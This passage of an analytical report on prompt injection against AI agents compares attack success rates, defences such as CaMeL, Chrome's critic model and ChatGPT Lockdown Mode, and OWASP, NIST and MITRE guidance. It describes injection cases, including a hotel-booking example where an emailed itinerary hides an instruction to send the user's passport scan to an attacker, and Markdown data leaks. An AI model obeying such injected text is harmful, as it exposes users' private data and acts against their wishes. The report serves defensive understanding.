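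Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a good result, but it does not rule out successful attacks. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of the situations users meet, up to about 2% of those situations could still be vulnerable, at the 95% confidence level. Attackers can also try cases outside the set, as they can with the 72 scenarios in the evaluation of Claude Code.

Gray Swan's benchmark contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. The Space Lab reports that after 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time on Opus 5, 5.5% on Opus 4.8 and 20.0% on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference between the two Claude models is consistent with Anthropic's statement that resistance to prompt injection is among Opus 5's largest improvements in agent safety. The benchmark covers coding, tools and graphical interfaces, so its rates can't be compared directly with those for the browser.

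| Model | Test | Without added safeguards | With safeguards | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Browser, adaptive attacker, 2025 | 13.8% | 1.9% | Anthropic |
| Opus 4.5 | Browser, adaptive attacker, 2025 | 8.0% | 1.4% | Anthropic |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use, 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.8 | Browser, 129 environments | About 31% | – | VentureBeat |
| Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 3.7% | 0% | The Space Lab |

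The two rows from 2025 are comparable, as are the two columns within a row. The rows for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 probably are too, if Anthropic kept the same attacks and counted successes the same way. The table as a whole doesn't show a trend, because the tests changed along with the models. The row for Opus 4.6 counts a test case as a success if any of 200 attempts worked, which gives a much higher figure.

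Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, states that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better in every prompt injection test it reports. However, when acting as an agent without the usual safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. Resisting injected instructions and refusing a user's harmful requests are separate abilities, and a developer can improve one while the other gets worse. Two newer models followed on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

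Companies are hard to compare because most publish few injection results. According to VentureBeat's survey of the documents available in mid-2026, Anthropic reported results for tools, coding, computer use and browsers, and showed how some rates rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for known attacks through connectors. Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models, and Meta reported one test of agent tasks. A company that publishes a 31% attack success rate can look worse than one that publishes nothing, which discourages disclosure.

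Independent tests can also give very different results for the same model. In *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues placed injected instructions in the reviews, ratings and product details of a simulated online shop. They tested two web agents with each of two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the attacks' success rates ranged from 42% to 69% across the four combinations. In Gray Swan's competition, GPT-5 carried out the harmful action in at most about 3% of attempts.

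Both results can be correct. The researchers had selected their attacks in trials on other models and discarded many that were unsuitable, whereas the competition counted every attempt. The researchers also found that success depended on how closely the attacker's aim matched what the user wanted, and choosing products and placing orders is already part of a shopping agent's job. The software around the model also mattered, because switching models had different effects in the two agents. A rate measured for GPT-5 in one product therefore can't be applied to another product that uses it.

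PromptArmor has since built a benchmark around longer office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* claims successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, for which it says no other known benchmark has recorded a successful attack. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so the claim needs independent checking. But the competition also gives reason to expect that a model with a near-zero attack success rate on one set of attacks will do worse on a set designed to be harder.

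## Limits on what a hijacked agent can do

Any model may eventually follow an injected instruction, so some defences limit what a hijacked agent can do. They control which accounts, files and websites the agent can reach, and let ordinary software or a person stop an action.

### Logins, websites, files and approvals

The simplest limit is to keep the agent logged out. OpenAI advised Atlas users to do this whenever a task didn't need their accounts, and otherwise to log in only to the sites the task required. A logged-out agent can't read the user's mail or order anything through the user's shopping accounts. In Brave's attack on Comet, such an agent would have had no access to the user's mailbox. A hijacked agent can still give a false answer or pass on whatever the user typed in the request. Staying logged out also prevents the agent from doing some of the jobs people most want done, such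 as sorting mail.

Another limit is a list of websites the agent may contact. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) shows settings that let a programmer choose which domains Codex may contact and which types of web request it may make. Such a list blocks the attacker's own server, but data can still leak through a permitted site that stores or relays it, as Google Forms did in the attack on Superhuman. The list suits a coding agent that needs a few documentation sites much better than an agent that compares hotels across the web.

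Developers can also block access to files, as Perplexity eventually did with local file addresses in Comet. A sandbox, a closed environment for the agent's commands, can block access to everything the task doesn't need. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* describes a tool, nono, that makes the operating system refuse access to sensitive folders, whatever the model does. The agent can still damage files inside the sandbox or send them out through a permitted connection, as Claude Cowork did. The user also has to work out in advance which files the agent will need. In OpenClaw, the agent that the Cline attacker installed on other people's computers, the sandbox is off by default.

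Finally, the software can ask the user before the agent pays, sends or deletes something. An attentive user can then stop an attack that no developer foresaw. But the user can't stop an action that the software doesn't ask about, as when Operator typed into a page that transmitted each keystroke. Each question also interrupts the user, and users who are asked too often answer less reliably.

### Confirmation fatigue

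Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) warn in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that a tired or overloaded user may approve an unsafe action. Expertise offers limited protection against such mistakes. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) gives the example of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing attack while jet-lagged.

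These are good reasons to expect the same problem with AI agents, but they don't show how often users approve a hijacked agent's requests. To measure that, researchers would have to mix injected actions with genuine ones over days of normal work.

One remedy is to ask the user less often. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) proposes three levels of approval. The agent could read public data without asking, would need a quick confirmation to move a user's file if untrusted text had influenced the action, and would need stronger approval to send email or money. This should mean fewer questions, but someone has to decide which actions are harmless, and Anthropic wrongly treated Claude Code's domain lookups as harmless.

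Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) requires approval only when an agent meets all of the rule's three conditions. One example is a travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's private details. The assistant asks for approval before every reservation or payment, and it opens only web addresses that came from trusted sources, never ones the model composed.

Meta says this assistant meets only two of the conditions, reading untrusted content and having access to private data. But it can still book and pay, so the classification depends on the user checking each request. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm requests without checking them.

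The rule is advice to developers, and how well it protects users depends on how developers implement it. In the travel assistant, code can enforce the limit on addresses, while a person decides about bookings. Meta admits that human approval is impractical for agents that work in the background. It is researching agents that would supervise other agents, but the decision would then depend on a model's judgement again.

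### One model plans and another reads

A more thorough approach keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed using two models. A "quarantined" model with no tools reads emails and web pages, so the planning model, which sees the user's request and can call tools, never has to read them. The planning model refers to the quarantined model's output by a label, and ordinary software replaces the label with the text before displaying or sending it.

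An injected instruction therefore can't make the agent call a new tool, but researchers at Google DeepMind found that it can still change the data used in a planned call. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. The agent then carries out the planned steps correctly but sends the document to the attacker.

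To close this gap, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", in 2025. As Willison and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain, it handles a task in five steps:

1. The planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
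3. When the program needs a fact from an email or document, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model, which has to return a specified type of value, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. Anything it computes from that value inherits the tags.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the call and the tags against a policy for that tool. It then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

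In the example with Bob, the address has a tag showing that it came from the meeting notes. The policy for sending email requires a trusted recipient, so the interpreter asks the user unless the address is already on a trusted list. Even if the attacker completely controls the quarantined model's answer, they can't use it to remove the tag.

Code enforces the order of the steps and restricts where the data may go. A model still writes the plan and extracts the facts, and people have to write and maintain the policies.

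CaMeL also leaves some harm possible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to email today's schedule to the boss. An injected instruction in a calendar entry can change the email's contents but not its recipient. Tallam and Miller point out that data can leak without appearing in any message. If a program reads a secret number and requests a web page that many times, the server's owner can learn the number by counting the requests.

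Nikolaou and colleagues criticise CaMeL for applying a policy only when the program reaches a tool call, because a plan that breaks a rule in its last step may already have run for a long time. Their extension checks the finished plan for such violations before the agent calls any tool, then has the planning model repair the plan.

### Attacks blocked and tasks lost

The main test of CaMeL uses AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with and without injected instructions. Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in its original evaluation, though their citation for this figure leads to an unrelated paper.

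Two injections succeeded in that evaluation, according to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026). In one, the user had asked the agent to make a payment by following a document's instructions, a case that CaMeL's developers had said it was not meant to prevent. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews that included the attacker's text, and the benchmark counted this as a successful attack. Other systems of this type failed on the same cases. Rules about where data may go can't distinguish the attack from the task when the user asks the agent to show a stranger's text or follow its instructions.

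In a later rerun reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 tasks when not under attack, a much lower rate than in the earlier run. SecureClaw, the paper's own rival system, completed 59 of the same tasks but let a few attacks through. *The LLMbda Calculus*, which also presents a rival system, likewise reports that CaMeL blocked every attack with its policies on but completed far fewer tasks. With the policies off, some injections succeeded.

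Both reruns come from researchers with a reason to emphasise CaMeL's drawbacks, and *SecureClaw* used an adapted version. The setup can also affect the results substantially. An ordinary agent can work out the format of a tool's result by looking at it, but CaMeL's planner has to write code for the result before seeing it, and AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions don't give the format. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL needs these format details to perform reasonably well and that its developers had added them for the original evaluation. A rerun without them would make CaMeL look worse than it is. The true performance loss is therefore uncertain, but it is clearly large enough for users to notice.

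For the median AgentDojo task, CaMeL also needed 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output as an agent with no defence, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).

The zero rate in *SecureClaw* is more convincing than the near-zero rates of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. Those defences relied on a model recognising or resisting an attack, so a better attack could get through. In CaMeL, even a perfect injected instruction can't add a step to a program the planner has already written, as long as the interpreter works correctly.

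An exception occurs when the user lets a document's instructions determine what the agent does. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes a task to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's planner wrote a program in which the file's contents determined which of the available tools to call, and two attacks succeeded when CaMeL's policies were turned off.

### Booking a hotel from an emailed itinerary

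Suppose a user asks an agent to book the cheapest hotel for the nights in a conference itinerary, at no more than $200 a night. The itinerary is in an email that contains an injected instruction to find the scan of the user's passport in the mailbox and send it to an outside address. The attacker has also changed one of the dates. The table compares an agent without limits, one that asks before sending or paying, and one with a design like CaMeL's.

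| Step | No limits | Confirmation | Separated design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the itinerary | Runs | Runs | Quarantined model returns only a city and two dates |
| Find the passport scan (injected) | Runs | Runs | Not in the plan |
| Send the scan (injected) | Runs | Stops if the user refuses | Not in the plan |
| Search for hotels | Runs with the false date | Runs with the false date | Runs with the false date |
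| Book and pay | Runs | Runs if the user approves | Runs if the user approves, because the dates came from an email |

Without limits, the agent sends the passport scan, books the hotel and reports a successful booking. If the agent must ask for confirmation before sending the scan, the outcome depends on how the user answers in the middle of the task. An attentive user would probably refuse to send a passport to an unfamiliar address, but some hotels do ask for identification, and a hurried traveller might assume that this one had.

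In the separated design, the planner never receives the instruction about the passport. It has already written a program that reads the email, searches for hotels, sorts them by price and books one. The quarantined model may try to follow the instruction, but it has no tools, and the interpreter expects only a city and two dates from it.

None of the three settings blocks the false date. The separated design can show that the date came from an email, but only someone who knows when the conference takes place can tell that it is wrong. The user still has to approve the booking, but that is the only question they have to read.

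The separated design gives up some flexibility. If the itinerary splits the stay between two cities, an ordinary agent can book two hotels, but a program written for one city will fail or make the wrong booking. If the user had asked for a quiet hotel instead of the cheapest, the quarantined model would have to read descriptions and reviews. A hotel could then influence the choice through text it wrote, even though every step followed the plan.

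### Why general-purpose agents are hard to restrict

The hotel task works in a separated design because the planner can predict most of the steps. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as they and their defences rely on current language models. They recommend building narrower agents that can no longer do anything harmful once they have read untrusted text.

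One example is a customer service agent that can only choose from a fixed list of actions, such as sending a link to the customer's last order. It never reads the result of an action, so a stranger's text can't reach it that way. Another agent looks for invoices to send to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file could cause that model to misclassify it as an invoice, but it can't make the agent send any other file. Both designs protect well, but neither agent could take on a new kind of task without a developer's help.

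Computer-use agents are particularly hard to restrict because the effect of an action depends on what is on the screen. A policy can check the recipient of an email, but a click at a certain point might open a menu or delete an account. The agent also normally looks at the screen before each action, which a separated planner isn't allowed to do.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, got around this by having the planner write a program with branches for whatever might appear on the screen. A quarantined model checks the screen for, say, a cookie notice, and the interpreter picks the branch that matches its output. The programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. The design used 1.88 times as much text as an unprotected agent.

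Foerster and colleagues report that their design retained up to 57% of the performance of leading models. That figure is based on the best of five attempts at each task. The unprotected Claude agent completed 109 of the automatically checked tasks. The separated version completed 62 of them when given five attempts at each, but only 31 (28%) when given one. The lower figure is more realistic for a task like booking a hotel, because an agent that fails may already have paid for the wrong room.

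An attacker can also make one of the planned conditions appear true on the screen. The agent then takes a legitimate branch at the wrong moment and may end up on the attacker's website. Foerster and colleagues tried two additional checks on the quarantined model's output, and attacks got past both. They left out CaMeL's policies because those are hard to write for clicks. Their design shows that a separated planner can work on a computer screen, but at a high cost and with less protection than on AgentDojo.

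### Chrome's combination of code and models

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google restricts the Gemini agent in its browser. The design takes some ideas from CaMeL but, unlike CaMeL, lets the planning model read web pages and choose the next action from what it finds there. Parker acknowledges that this leaves the model vulnerable to injected instructions.

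Google instead shields a second model, the User Alignment Critic, from unfiltered web text and has it approve or reject each proposed action. The critic sees a description of the action, so text on a page can't reach it directly. Google Cloud calls it a gatekeeper that vetoes an action if an attack has taken over the agent. However, the critic has little information to judge by. It should easily reject sending a passport scan during a hotel search, but booking the wrong hotel would look much like what the user asked for.

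Google also limits the agent to websites that are relevant to the task. The full design has one list of origins the agent may read and another of origins where it may also click and type. Chrome's code can enforce the lists, for example by not passing the contents of an unrelated advertisement to the model. But when the agent tries to visit a new site, a version of the critic decides whether the site is relevant.

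| Question | What decides |
|---|---|
| May the agent open an address that the model composed? | Code: only known, public addresses |
| Is this a sensitive site, such as a bank? | Code: a list of sites, followed by a question to the user |
| Is a new website relevant to the task? | A model |
| Does the action fit the user's request? | A model |
| Does the page contain an injected instruction? | A model |
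| Does this action need the user's approval, as a purchase or message would? | Partly a model |

The check on addresses should stop the agent from adding private data to the end of a web address, as ChatGPT did in Rehberger's plugin attack. The password rule is also strong, because the model has no direct access to stored passwords and the user must approve a login through Google's password manager. Approval of purchases is less certain, because Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause" before such actions.

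Google first released a simpler version without the separate read-only list. This may be why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found in early 2026 that Gemini in Chrome still read frames from other websites. Zenity's successful attacks that August show that the combined defences could fail, but not how many attempts the critic or the lists had stopped.

### ChatGPT without live web access

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode relies much less on a model's judgement. OpenAI introduced it for organisations on 13 February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts on 4 June. It turns off agent mode, deep research and file downloads, and limits web browsing to copies of pages that OpenAI has already stored. An attacker may still inject an instruction for ChatGPT to send data to the attacker's website, but the software makes no live request to that site.

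Willison approved of this because it removes one of his three conditions for data theft, a way to send the data out, without relying on another AI system to detect attacks. He also concluded that ChatGPT's default settings don't provide robust protection against a determined data thief. OpenAI says most users don't need the mode.

OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists several remaining risks. An injected instruction in a stored page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong. In organisations, administrators decide which connected apps stay available, and an app that can write to an outside service may let an attacker receive data. Codex keeps its own network access.

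Lockdown Mode protects data by disabling much of what makes ChatGPT an agent. ChatGPT can't book a hotel, for example, because agent mode is off. Personal users can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat, and they are most likely to do so for tasks that combine private data with live websites.

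## How standards bodies and security agencies recorded the flaw

Many of the limits developers place on agents follow two old rules of computer security: give a program only the access it needs, and have a person approve its riskiest actions. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes "top ten" lists of security risks for several kinds of software. It applied both rules to prompt injection on 1 July 2023, in the first draft of its list for applications built on language models.

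### OWASP's list in 2023

OWASP (2023) put prompt injection first in the draft, as entry LLM01, and described its direct and indirect forms. In one example, a user asks for a summary of a web page, and hidden text on the page makes the model ask for private information and send it out through Markdown. In another, text on a website makes a shopping plugin buy something without the user's permission. The references included the paper by Greshake and colleagues and Rehberger's posts on ChatGPT plugins. Rehberger had published his theft of a user's email only six weeks earlier, so the research quickly reached guidance for developers.

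OWASP advised developers to give the model the fewest privileges it needs and to require explicit approval before it changes anything on the user's behalf. It also told them to keep untrusted content separate from the user's prompt and to treat the model itself as an untrusted user. The last recommendation may be the most useful. Websites check what visitors submit before acting on it, and a developer can check the model's output the same way, in ordinary code that an injected instruction can't override.

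OWASP (2023) released version 1.0 of its threat list on 1 August and version 1.1 on 16 October. By then the project had nearly 500 members, who had proposed 43 threats and voted to reduce them to ten. In version 1.1, OWASP (2023) stated that there is "no fool-proof prevention within the LLM", because a model does not separate instructions from outside data. One of its examples is the image leak that Samoilenko and Rehberger had found that spring, which ChatGPT still had when version 1.1 came out.

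In version 1.1, OWASP recommended using OpenAI's role labels to show the model where each piece of text came from. Developers still do this, but the suggestion looks weaker now because Ye and colleagues later found that models rely largely on the style of a text, even when the label contradicts it.

### How the advice changed

The "2025" edition came out on 18 November 2024. OWASP (2024) now included injections that nobody intended as attacks. For example, an employer puts an instruction in a job advertisement to detect applications written by AI, and an applicant unknowingly triggers it by asking a chatbot to improve a CV. The edition also covered instructions hidden in images. OWASP had used "jailbreaking" as another name for direct injection in 2023, but now called it one form of prompt injection.

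OWASP's new definition was less clear than the old one. OWASP wrote that prompt injection occurs when "user prompts" change the model's behaviour in unintended ways, which doesn't fit indirect injection, but it described the indirect form correctly a few paragraphs later.

OWASP recommended five measures in version 1.1 and seven in the 2025 edition, and it changed their order. Version 1.1 started with limiting the model's access and requiring user approval. The 2025 edition moved these to fourth and fifth place and started with developer instructions that tell the model to ignore attempts to change those instructions. OWASP may not have meant the order as a ranking, but a developer who worked down the 2025 list would have begun with a measure that depends on the model obeying its instructions, which is what fails in a prompt injection.

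OWASP published a separate list for agents, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), on 9 December 2025. Its first entry is "agent goal hijack", with EchoLeak as the example. Other entries cover the misuse of legitimate tools, leaked credentials and memory poisoning. The list also introduced a principle of "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, limited tasks. This goes beyond least privilege, because a mail agent may need permission to send messages without needing the freedom to decide on its own when to send one.

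The third edition of the original list appeared on 4 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. It again ranked prompt injection first. OWASP now advised developers to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to restrict what the model may do and where its output may go. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security vendor Invicti, quotes the edition as telling developers to stop trying to build a model that nobody can fool. This advice is close to OWASP's 2023 position, from which the 2025 edition had departed, but has much more evidence behind it.

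The 2026 edition also divides the subject between the two lists. The older list covers models used as components of applications, and the agent list covers models that act using their own tools and memory. Most of the products researchers have attacked since 2024 belong under both. Excessive agency, the risk that a system has more tools, permissions or freedom than its job requires, rose from sixth to third place.

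In September 2026, OWASP (2026) announced that it had taken over the Agent Control Standard, a project donated to it. OWASP intends to use the standard to extend its written guidance to controls that operate while an agent is running.

### NIST, MITRE and the UK's cyber security agency

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covered prompt injection in a broader catalogue of attacks on machine learning. The first edition came out in January 2024, though its report number includes 2023. Joseph Thacker, a security researcher quoted by SecurityWeek, praised the report for naming parts of prompt injection that had lacked good labels and for including work on indirect prompt injection.

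NIST published the next edition on 24 March 2025, according to National Law Review's *NIST Finalizes Cyber Attack Guidance for Adversarial Machine Learning*. The edition's lead author, Vassilev, said in a presentation that the changes included revised classes of attack on generative AI and new material on agents and supply chains. The edition also has an index of individual attacks and mitigations, which he expected would help companies build products that check whether a system complies with the guidance.

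Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) intend the catalogue in *Adversarial Machine Learning* as a common language for other standards and practice guides. According to an OECD summary, it also gives mitigations for every category of attack and assesses their limits. The assessment of limits is valuable for prompt injection because a developer who reads only a list of defences could easily conclude that applying all of them solves the problem.

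MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, includes prompt injection in ATLAS, its catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Each technique has a number, so that security teams can record what they have seen in the same terms. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* describes the technique as a possible first foothold for further steps in an attack. MITRE's *Indirect* defines the indirect form as injection through a separate channel, such as text or multimedia from a database or website.

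ATLAS also records how far each technique has progressed towards use in real attacks. PromptRiskDB, an outside website that keeps a copy of ATLAS, lists prompt injection in general as "realized" but indirect injection only as "demonstrated". The lower rating fits the searches of the public web, which found many instructions but few thefts. The unauthorised release of Cline in February 2026 would be a good reason to raise it, if the attacker really got in through the title of a GitHub issue.

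The case studies in the entry on indirect prompt injection include an exercise of 3 February 2026 in which HiddenLayer used a web page to make the agent OpenClaw run a malicious script. The entry lists only two mitigations. One is to keep logs, which can help a company find out that someone submitted a hostile prompt but won't stop an agent from following it. PromptRiskDB links no defences to a related technique, planting instructions in a public application that an agent is likely to read. The case study for that technique is a June 2025 demonstration by Cato Networks using Jira Service Management, which companies use to handle support requests.

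The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned developers in 2023 that there were as yet "no surefire mitigations" and that the problem might be inherent in the technology (quoted in Physea Labs' *Can prompt injection be fully prevented?*). In 2025, the agency compared prompt injection to SQL injection.

None of these documents binds a developer. OWASP is a voluntary community, NIST's catalogue is guidance, and ATLAS describes attacks without setting requirements. A customer could still write OWASP's recommendations into a contract, or ask a supplier to explain why its product doesn't follow them.

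The documents are also not fully independent of each other, since the organisations draw on the same research. Vassilev reviewed OWASP's agent list, and the 2026 edition of the older list has an appendix linking its entries to NIST's and MITRE's. Their agreement therefore adds little evidence that the advice works, but a developer who consulted any one of the documents would have learned about the attack.

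### Two recommendations compared

All of OWASP's documents up to the end of 2025 include access limits and human approval, but the wording changed in important ways.

| OWASP document | Limits on access | Approval by a person |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, July 2023 | The fewest privileges the model needs to function | Before the model changes anything for the user |
| Version 1.1, October 2023 | The minimum for its intended operations, with separate access tokens for the model | Before "privileged operations", such as sending or deleting email |
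| 2025 edition, November 2024 | The same minimum, with the application holding the tokens and code handling the functions | Before "high-risk actions" |
| Agent list, December 2025 | Least privilege and least agency | Human oversight |

Rehberger's attack through the Zapier plugin stole the contents of an email without sending or deleting any mail or changing anything in the user's account. The attack would still have worked if a developer had asked for approval in every case where the first draft required it and in both of version 1.1's examples. A cautious developer might count reading a mailbox as a privileged operation, but the examples suggest otherwise. As written, the approval rule protects users better from unwanted changes than from theft.

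Limits on access should fill that gap, but they depend on what a developer considers an agent's "intended operations". For an AI browser, these include opening any website the user can open, so Perplexity could have argued that Comet had no more access than it needed. If the rule applied to each task separately, an agent summarising a Reddit discussion could have opened only that page, and Brave's attack would have failed when the agent tried to open Gmail. OWASP's wording permits either reading. Separate limits for each task are much safer but harder to build, because the software has to determine what a task requires before the agent begins.

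The agent list also has an entry, one of ten, for agents whose confident, polished explanations mislead people into approving harmful actions. This warning, published in December 2025, applies to the confirmation screens that the same organisation recommended.

### Why few prompt injections have a CVE number

Standards bodies describe the class of flaw, but a public catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) records individual cases. An authorised organisation, often the product's developer, can give a flaw a number and publish a short description. EchoLeak, for example, is CVE-2025-32711. OWASP's 2025 edition cites CVE-2024-5184, a flaw in an email assistant that let an attacker inject instructions, access sensitive information and manipulate messages.

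The system works best for software that people install, because an administrator can look up the number, see which versions have the flaw and update them. With a hosted service such as ChatGPT, the company updates the program on its own servers, so customers have nothing to install. The company may therefore see no reason to request a number, and outsiders may never learn of the flaw unless the person who found it publishes an account. But EchoLeak has an entry even though Microsoft fixed it on its own servers.

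A developer who doesn't accept that a report describes a flaw is even less likely to assign the flaw a number. Anthropic closed Rehberger's report on computer use as "informative", OpenAI initially refused to fix the image leak in ChatGPT, and Google classed the one in Antigravity as intended behaviour. All three attacks worked, but someone counting prompt injections in a vulnerability database could easily miss them and so underestimate how often the same mistake has returned.

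Even when a flaw has an entry, it can be hard to decide whether to count it as a prompt injection. In OWASP's 2026 list, EchoLeak could fall under prompt injection because of its cause or under sensitive information disclosure because of its effect. It could also fall under improper output handling, which now explicitly covers programs that automatically load outside resources named in a model's answer. Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth place in the same edition. If each case has to go under one heading, the total for prompt injection depends on how cases are classified as well as on the number of flaws.

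OWASP checked its members' votes against incident records for the first time. According to Invicti, it collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and found enough detail to classify 6,639 of them. Prompt injection would not have made the top ten based on incidents alone, but it stayed in first place because the vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

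Infosecurity Magazine quotes OWASP's explanation that "teams fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. This is probably partly true, since models do ignore most crude attempts. But it is hard to reconcile with Rehberger's finding that every coding agent he reviewed in August 2025 had flaws. Missing CVE numbers, entries filed under other headings, and criminals' apparent lack of interest would produce the same low count. It is impossible to tell from the figures which explanation is right. It would help if OWASP published how many of the incidents began with an injected instruction, whatever their heading.

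First place in the ranking therefore mainly reflects what security specialists worry about, and some of them have a commercial interest in the result. Zenity's chief technology officer was one of the reviewers of the agent list, and PromptArmor and Palo Alto Networks support the wider project. These companies also published several of the most thorough demonstrations, so their opinion is informed, but a ranking by votes doesn't measure how often users are harmed.

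### What a developer could have known by July 2023

From 1 July 2023, any developer could read in a free public document that text on a web page might take control of a model, that data could leak out through Markdown, and that the model should have few privileges. Of the eight products whose launch and first public attack can be dated, only Bing Chat and ChatGPT plugins came out before then. Of the 13 data leaks through images and links described earlier, nine came to the developer's attention after version 1.1 had given the image leak as an example, though some of the products already existed by then.

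This matters most for smaller companies. OpenAI had its own testers and knew about prompt injection in plugins before OWASP's project began. A company adding an assistant to a mail or writing application may have had nobody who followed Rehberger's blog. OWASP wrote in version 1.1 that developers had until then been left with "scattered resources". After 2023, a company would find it much harder to excuse a leak by saying that the information was difficult to find.

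The evidence is more direct for large companies. The reviewers of the agent list included two leaders of Microsoft's team for testing AI systems and a security leader at Amazon Web Services, so somebody at each company knew the list in detail before it was published. This does not show whether the engineers building a particular product had read it, which may well have varied from team to team in companies of that size.

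Following OWASP's advice was not always enough. OpenAI built confirmations into Operator, in line with that advice, but Rehberger still found a way around them. Other failures came from ignoring the advice. Almost two and a half years after OWASP's first draft, Cline's maintainers gave Claude far more permissions than it needed.

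## What SQL injection and cross-site scripting show about recurring flaws

Developers repeated well-documented security mistakes long before they built AI agents. Two of the most common are SQL injection and cross-site scripting, in which a program treats untrusted text as an instruction, as a language model does in a prompt injection. Both have had effective fixes for many years, yet they still held the top two places in MITRE's December 2025 ranking of dangerous software flaws.

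### A surname in a database command

Many websites keep their records in a database and send it commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a library's website lets staff look up readers by surname. The programmer writes a command with a gap in it, and the website pastes in whatever the user types. For Smith, the database receives:

`SELECT * FROM readers WHERE surname = 'Smith'`

The quotation marks show where the name begins and ends. For O'Reilly, the command becomes:

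`SELECT * FROM readers WHERE surname = 'O'Reilly'`

The database treats the apostrophe in O'Reilly as the end of the name. It then tries to read the remaining letters as part of the command and reports an error. An attacker could instead put valid SQL after the apostrophe to read or delete other people's records.

Removing apostrophes would stop this particular problem, but the library would then record the wrong name. MITRE's *2011 CWE/SANS Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Errors* (2011) makes this point with the same surname. In *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI also advise against relying on filters, calling them brittle and saying that attackers can often get around them.

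They recommend parameterised queries instead. The website sends the command with a placeholder and passes the name separately:

`SELECT * FROM readers WHERE surname = ?`

The database interprets the command as a search of one table for one surname before it uses the name. It then compares the text it receives with the surnames on file, treating an apostrophe as just another character. This works for any text, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet, because it removes the cause of the flaw from that command.

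Placeholders protect only the commands that use them. They can stand for a value such as a surname, but not for the name of a table or column, so if users can choose which column to sort by, the programmer has to check their choice against a fixed list.

### A comment that runs in another visitor's browser

Cross-site scripting does something similar to web pages. A page is a text with tags in angle brackets, which tell the browser what is a heading, an image or a script. Suppose a recipe website shows readers' comments, and someone posts this one:

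`<script>alert("Hello")</script>`

If the website inserts the comment unchanged, the next visitor's browser runs it as a script and opens a box with the word "Hello". The browser assigns the script the website's origin because it arrives as part of the website's page. The same-origin policy therefore lets a malicious script read what the visitor can see on that website and act there as the visitor.

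The fix is output escaping. Before inserting the comment, the website replaces characters that have a special meaning in HTML, so `<` becomes `&lt;`. The browser displays this code as an angle bracket but doesn't treat it as the start of a tag, so visitors see the comment as its author typed it and any script in it doesn't run. Many web frameworks, the ready-made code on which programmers build websites, escape inserted text automatically unless the programmer turns this off.

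Escaping is less straightforward than using a parameterised query, because text inside a web address or a script needs different treatment from text in a paragraph. A website that lets people format their comments also can't escape everything.

Cross-site scripting resembles prompt injection more closely than SQL injection does, because even after escaping, a user's comment and the page's own code reach the browser as one text. Escaping works because browsers follow exact rules about which characters start a tag. Language models have no such rules, so even if a developer puts markers around an email, no change to its characters guarantees that a model will treat the email only as information.

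### The top two flaws in 2010 and 2025

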